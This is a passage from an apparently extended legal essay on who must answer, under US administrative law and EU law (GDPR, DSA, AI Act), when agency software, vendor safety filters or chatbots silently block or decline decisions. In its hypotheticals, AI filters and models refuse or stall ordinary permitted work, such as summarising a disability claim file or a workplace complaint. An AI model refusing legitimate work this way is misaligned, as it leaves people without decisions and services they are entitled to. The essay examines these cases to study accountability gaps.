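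Walters accepts much of this. He thinks tight budgets and the large number of laws make some inaction inevitable, and even desirable. But he argues that courts can filter out routine cases through existing requirements, such as the rule that an agency's action must be final, and save their authority for the important ones.

Scarce resources are a strong argument for letting an agency set its own priorities, but a weaker one for never asking what those priorities are. Marshall's approach would have met most of the concern about resources by making review easy for an agency to pass. Even so, the critics' reforms would not cover every non-answer, because Walters writes about inaction that officials intend, and the factory with the leak was overlooked by accident.

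### An application that nobody processes

People waiting for a decision on their own case have a much better claim than people who want the government to act against somebody else. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court explained what they have to show. Environmental groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management for allowing off-road vehicles to damage federal land in Utah. A statute required the Bureau to keep certain areas fit to become protected wilderness.

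The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires an agency to take. The statute set the Bureau a goal but let it choose how to meet that goal, and a judge who enforced such a goal would be supervising the agency's daily work. By contrast, a 1996 law gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue certain regulations, so a court could have ordered it to issue them but could not have dictated their content.

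This gives judges a way around Polsby's objection to studying non-events, because they count only the omissions that break a specific legal duty.

A decision on an application for benefits is clearly a discrete action. Suppose a woman applies for a federal disability benefit and her file describes an assault. A safety filter blocks the summary of her file, and the agency's software holds the file until there is one. Two years later she has no decision. The APA requires agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time", so a court can review the delay. She also has standing, because the agency has not decided her own application.

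Whether two years is too long depends on six factors that the D.C. Circuit drew from earlier cases in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), now called the TRAC factors. Consumer groups had asked the FCC in 1979 to determine whether AT&T had overcharged its customers. The FCC collected comments by the end of that year and then did nothing for almost five years.

| TRAC factor | The stalled disability claim |
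|---|---|
| A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take | Two years looks long if similar claims take six months |
| A timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable | This helps her only if the statute has one |
| Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake | This favours her |
| The court considers the effect on competing priorities | Other claimants may be waiting too, but a technical fault is a poor excuse |
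| The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how much | She has no income from the benefit while she waits |
| The court need not find any impropriety | She need not prove that anyone meant to delay her claim |

The last factor matters most for AI systems. In the other cases, from the Pension Credit question to the islanders' objection, a person would have to learn what a system did before she could complain about it. This woman needs to know only when she applied and that no decision has been made, even if she never learns what the filter did.

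The fourth factor is the most likely to defeat her. In 2001, ten petitions from groups seeking federal recognition as Native American tribes were waiting for the government to take them up, and government auditors estimated that resolving them all could take 15 years. One of the groups, the Mashpee, sued over the delay. A trial court ordered the Bureau of Indian Affairs to take up its petition at once, but the D.C. Circuit overturned the order in 2003. Moving one petition to the front of a queue makes the others wait longer. If a fault is holding up the disability claimant's file, she can reply that reading it would take the agency no more work than reading anyone else's. But to make that argument, she would have to know about the fault after all.

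Courts are also cautious about remedies. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* explains that courts defer more to an agency's own priorities where Congress has set no deadline. In the AT&T case, the D.C. Circuit did not order the FCC to decide because the FCC promised to finish. The court kept jurisdiction over the case and told the FCC to report on its progress every 60 days. It had found a four-year delay unreasonable in an earlier case.

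If she won, the court could order the agency to decide her claim but not to grant it. Her victory would also do little for other people. In another case from 1984, the Supreme Court struck down an order setting deadlines for a whole class of disability claims in Vermont, while still allowing judges to help individual claimants. If the filter has stalled 3,000 files, a court may therefore deal with only the few whose owners sue. The agency could resolve each of those cases by sending a decision, without changing the filter.

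Her position changes if the software closes the file as incomplete. The APA's definition of an "order" covers a negative final disposition, so the closure looks like a denial, and a court could ask whether it was arbitrary. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court similarly distinguished a denial, where an agency says no to a request, from a failure to act, where it omits an action without formally rejecting the request. If she receives a notice of closure, she would therefore have a stronger basis for a challenge than silence would give her.

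### An agency chatbot that does not answer

If the American government's chatbot on America.gov fails to answer a question about a benefit, a court will almost certainly have nothing to review.

The APA's definition lists five kinds of agency action: rules, orders, licences, sanctions and relief. An answer to a general question is not one of the first four. "Relief" includes action that benefits a person who has applied or petitioned for it. A lawyer might argue that answering a typed question falls into that category, but would still have to find a law that required the agency to answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* confirms that people can sue over an agency's failure to act only when the agency was required to take the action.

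The case would be different if Congress required an agency to tell applicants which documents were missing and the agency used a chatbot to do so, because leaving one out would then break a specific duty. The same might be true if the chatbot became the only way to apply and would not accept someone's application.

Otherwise the person has to apply for the benefit, because the law doesn't protect people who only ask questions. This is partly reasonable, since agencies would probably offer less informal help if they could be sued over every unanswered question. But it leaves out people who give up before applying, as the retired man with the Pension Credit question might.

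### A private company's model that refuses

The APA defines an agency as an "authority of the Government of the United States". It classes a corporation as a "person", the same category as the people who bring complaints against agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore not agencies, and a refusal by one of their models is not agency action, even if the user is a federal official.

The line makes sense because Congress gives agencies power to make rules and issue orders that bind people, and the APA governs how they use that power. A software company has no such power over the public. Its customers can bargain with it or leave, and the Pentagon did both. In that dispute, the courts reviewed what the government had done to Anthropic, not Claude's refusals.

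A person affected by a vendor's refusal has to seek a remedy from the agency that relied on the vendor. The disability claimant can do that because the agency must decide her claim within a reasonable time whatever software it buys, and it would be odd if a contractor's filter could excuse the agency from that duty. She does not need to sue the contractor or know its name.

The factory worker cannot do the same. Suppose an inspector asks a vendor's model to summarise her complaint, the model refuses because the complaint describes how to make a toxic gas, and the inspector drops the matter. The APA doesn't cover the company's refusal because the company is private. It does cover the inspector's choice, but courts presume they can't review a decision not to enforce. Neither the company nor the agency would have to justify itself to a judge, although both contributed to the result.

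### When the design of a tool amounts to a rule

Another way to get a court to consider a challenge is to treat the system's design as itself a decision. Federal agencies generally must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that software design can have the same effect as a rule without that process.

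Talbert, a data scientist who supports the American military, gives the example of a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to assess people it had arrested and recommend whether to detain or release them. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations without changing any published regulation, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

The other example is eCAT, which disability examiners at the Social Security Administration must use for initial decisions. It takes them through a series of screens and produces the agency's official explanation. If the software offers no place for a permissible line of reasoning, the explanation will not contain it, and a judge who reads the file later will not see that anything is missing. The agency once changed eCAT, without amending its regulations, to stop examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on one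 rule.

Talbert would require agencies to consider public consultation on a tool if it is mandatory in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, it limits the legally permissible reasoning across many cases, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review.

Arguing that a system's design is a rule has an advantage over a claim about inaction, because a rule is a discrete action that people can challenge under the APA. A plaintiff could challenge the design once, instead of each claimant suing over her own delay. Courts have already treated a policy of not enforcing the law as a rule, when they blocked the Obama administration's immigration programme.

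The immigration tool is the more convincing example, as Talbert acknowledges, because the agency removed an outcome. The change to eCAT may only have prevented a mistake. Agencies can also adopt rules about their own organisation and procedure without consulting the public, and they would probably describe most software changes as rules of that kind.

Many non-answers would fail Talbert's test or fit it awkwardly. A change to the cut-off for factory inspections could greatly change the results, but it would not limit anyone's reasoning in a record that a court later reads. A vendor's safety filter might not meet the APA's definition of a rule, which is an agency's statement "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". The vendor wrote the filter for all its customers, probably without disability law in mind. A claimant could argue that the agency adopted the filter when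 it required examiners to use the tool. That argument seems fair if the agency knew what the filter blocked, but harder to sustain if it did not.

Talbert also wants agencies to publish the main features of these systems, such as which options they offer and in what order. Publishing them would be useful even if courts rejected the rest of the argument. To help the disability claimant, though, an agency would also have to publish what its software does with a file when the summary is empty.

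## European law on scores, silence and reasons

In Germany, a woman known in court papers as OQ had much the same trouble as the American factory worker in finding someone who had to explain a decision against her. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that predicts whether people will repay. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

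Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

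The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning to OQ. The bank could not explain the score either, because banks generally do not have that information. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on the company that can fulfil it. SCHUFA also needs a legal ground for scoring people, which can be necessity for a contract, the person's explicit consent, or a law that authorises the scoring and protects the person's interests. The German judges seriously doubted that German law does this, but the Court left the question to them.

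OQ had first complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took almost 20 months to reject her complaint. SCHUFA argued that judges could check only whether the commissioner had handled it properly. The Court held that such rejections are subject to full judicial review, which is almost the reverse of the American presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney*. The GDPR also lets people sue if the authority tells them nothing about their complaint for three months.

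### The right to an explanation

The SCHUFA judgment left open how much a scoring company must explain. An Austrian case raised that question. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. In 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had not explained its assessment properly. The agency gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

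In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that the company might only need to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell her that she would have passed after two more years at the same address.

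A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Whether a missing score is a decision

OQ and CK both had scores. Suppose instead that a credit agency returns "no score available" for a man who has just moved to Germany, and that lenders turn down nearly everyone without a score. The SCHUFA judgment's reasoning fits his case well. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover many acts that affect a person, and the missing score settles his application just as a low one would. The agency is also the only party that knows why it had no score for him.

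Neither judgment deals with such a case, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. If a bank gave every unscored application to an employee who considered it properly, "no score available" would probably not count as a decision at that bank. The same output could fall under Article 22 at one bank and outside it at another, depending on what the bank does by default when there is no score. This makes sense from the applicant's point of view, but a credit agency may not know how each of its customers handles a missing score.

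Many abstentions would fall outside the SCHUFA rule. In the hospital experiment, clinicians missed more treatments when the model deferred, but far fewer than in "almost all cases", and they made each decision themselves. A separate directive covers police work to prevent crime, so the SCHUFA judgment does not directly apply to VioGén, even though a low score there largely determines what officers do.

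If the woman whose housing application lapsed lived in the EU, her best argument would be that the city's software made an automated decision when it closed her file after thirty days without anyone considering it. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. It is hard to call the blank summary a decision, because the caseworker did not rely on it for anything. If the closure counts as an automated decision, the city needs a legal ground for it and has to explain it to her on request, and she would not have to prove anything about the filter.

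The GDPR entitles people to ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, to see the data, and to learn whether it makes automated decisions about them. She might even find the empty summary this way, if the city had kept it and she was suspicious enough to ask.

### Giving silence a legal meaning

Lawmakers can also attach a consequence to silence, whatever caused it. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union does this for the EU's institutions. If an institution owes a person a binding decision, she must first call on it to act. If it has not stated its position after two months, she has another two months to sue. If she wins, the institution has to act, but the judges do not make the decision for it.

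The remedy for failure to act is narrow. A refusal counts as a position, so the applicant would have to challenge the refusal instead. In 1989 the Court of Justice held that private parties cannot use this remedy to make the European Commission take a member state to court, because the Commission may choose whether to do so. In 1985 the Court upheld the European Parliament's claim that the Council had failed to create a common transport policy, but only on the freedom to provide transport services, where the treaty set a definite obligation. The US Supreme Court drew much the same line in *Norton*.

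The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to add a smaller duty of this kind. A national authority can ask the Commission's AI Office to look into a suspected violation by certain AI systems. The office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or give the authority its reasons for not doing so. It doesn't owe those reasons to anyone the system has harmed.

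National rules cover far more ordinary cases. Spain's Law 39/2015 on administrative procedure requires authorities to decide every application by a deadline, which is three months if no other rule sets one. If an authority misses the deadline, the law treats its silence as an answer.

| | Silence counts as approval | Silence counts as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| When | The general rule for applications | Exceptions, including most social security benefits and claims for compensation from the state |
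| Legal effect | A real decision that ends the procedure | The applicant may appeal or go to court |
| If the authority decides late | It can only confirm the approval | It can still approve or refuse |

Suppose a woman in Spain applies for the minimum income benefit. The law gives the social security institute six months to decide and treats silence as refusal. A filter blocks the summary of her file, and nobody opens the file again. After six months, she can contest the refusal as if the institute had sent it by letter, and a judge can examine whether she qualifies and award her the benefit. The American disability claimant had to persuade a court that two years was too long, and could win only an order requiring the agency to decide.

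In the invented city, the deadline expired and left the tribunal with nothing to examine. Under the Spanish rule, the applicant could contest that expiry, which would have a known date and a responsible authority, without knowing that a filter exists. Where silence counts as approval, the authority also has a strong reason to look for stalled files, since a tool that blocks 200 of them could leave it with 200 approvals it never considered.

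Spanish law also covers the missing payslip. An authority that receives an incomplete application has to tell the applicant what is missing, give her ten days to supply it, and warn her that it will otherwise treat the application as withdrawn. If she doesn't supply it, the authority has to issue a decision declaring the application withdrawn. A city whose software closed incomplete files without telling applicants would be breaking this rule.

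A refusal by silence comes without reasons, which makes it harder to argue against. French law partly remedies this by letting the applicant request the reasons if the authority would have had to give them for a written refusal. The authority then has a month to reply.

Rules on silence do not help people who never apply, and do little for people who want the state to act against someone else. In Spain, reporting a violation does not by itself make a person a party to the case, so a worker's report about a leaking factory would not set a deadline for the authority to respond to the worker.

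### Reasons for a chatbot's refusal

A rule on silence cannot help someone whose chatbot declines to write a protest flyer, because she has not applied to an authority. Two EU laws require reasons in other situations, but neither fits her case well.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, covers hosting services, which store users' content. If a social network removes a user's post or suspends her account because her content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send her a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the rule she broke, any use of automated tools, and how she can contest the restriction.

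If she wrote the flyer herself and a social network removed it, the network would have to give her reasons, but when a chatbot declines to write it, there is no flyer to remove. A lawyer could argue that rejecting her prompt suspends part of the service, but the argument is weak because the article is mainly about content that a company stores for its users. She would have a better case if the company closed her account over her prompts, provided that the chatbot counted as a hosting service.

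On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This changes little for her. The additional duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). It remains unclear how far the designation covers conversations without a web search. Being a search engine does not make ChatGPT a hosting service, so the designation does not make Article 17 apply.

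It does require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, among other risks, and to undergo independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function in that assessment as a "related system". If the Commission agrees, it could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT declines political requests. Approved researchers will also be able to request data, so a team like Dai and colleagues might obtain records of refusals instead of paying to send thousands of prompts. This could expose a pattern of refusals, but a user whose single request for a flyer was refused would still get no explanation.

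EU law also gives companies a reason to make their AI systems refuse some requests. From 2 December 2026 the AI Act bans systems that foreseeably generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "refusal training" and prompt guardrails among the possible safeguards. The ban itself does not require a company to explain a refusal to the user.

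Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people significantly harmed by a decision about them can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on its developer. The duty covers high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits.

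A chatbot that declines to write a flyer is not making such a decision. A tool that summarises housing applications comes closer, but the Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, as long as they do not profile people. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court refused to treat a score as merely preparatory because that would have left people unprotected. The exemption could leave people similarly unprotected when a tool summarises their applications.

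Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments adopted in July postponed many duties for high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. The general starting date still covers it, as shown in *Article 113*, Holistic AI's copy of the amended provision.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for listed uses, such as credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
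| Main duties for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

The right in Article 86 may have almost no practical effect until December 2027, because the EU postponed the article that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. Systems on the market before that date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 does not cover the scoring tool it uses now, and never will if the tool stays the same. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list and does not depend on the postponed article. Until a court settles this, she would do better to rely on the GDPR, as CK did, although the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions.

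### Cost, misuse and formulaic explanations

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly by cost, since technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. A single office could explain its non-answers at little expense. If a city had 200 a year and each explanation took 20 minutes, the work would take about 67 hours. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could afford only explanations written by software.

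Deadlines may lead an overworked office to refuse doubtful applications just before time runs out. Where silence counts as approval, they may also result in approvals for people who do not qualify. Spanish law limits this second problem by treating an approval as void if the person lacks the essential requirements.

Reasons can also help people misuse a system. A bank can tell a borrower at little risk that lower debts would have changed her score, because paying off debts makes her a safer customer. But a fraudster who learns which detail triggered a fraud check will change that detail next time. The procedure for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a solution, since a judge or regulator can examine the sensitive part and decide how much the person may see. This would be practical for a disputed loan, but far too slow for millions of refused prompts.

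A company can also appear to comply by giving an explanation that doesn't explain the result. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the phone company had turned her down as not creditworthy. The Court held that the agency would have to explain any such difference. CK could point to this contradiction, but she was still in court trying to enforce the Austrian ruling in her favour more than five years after it was made. Someone who gets a vague explanation that matches the result may see no reason to question it.
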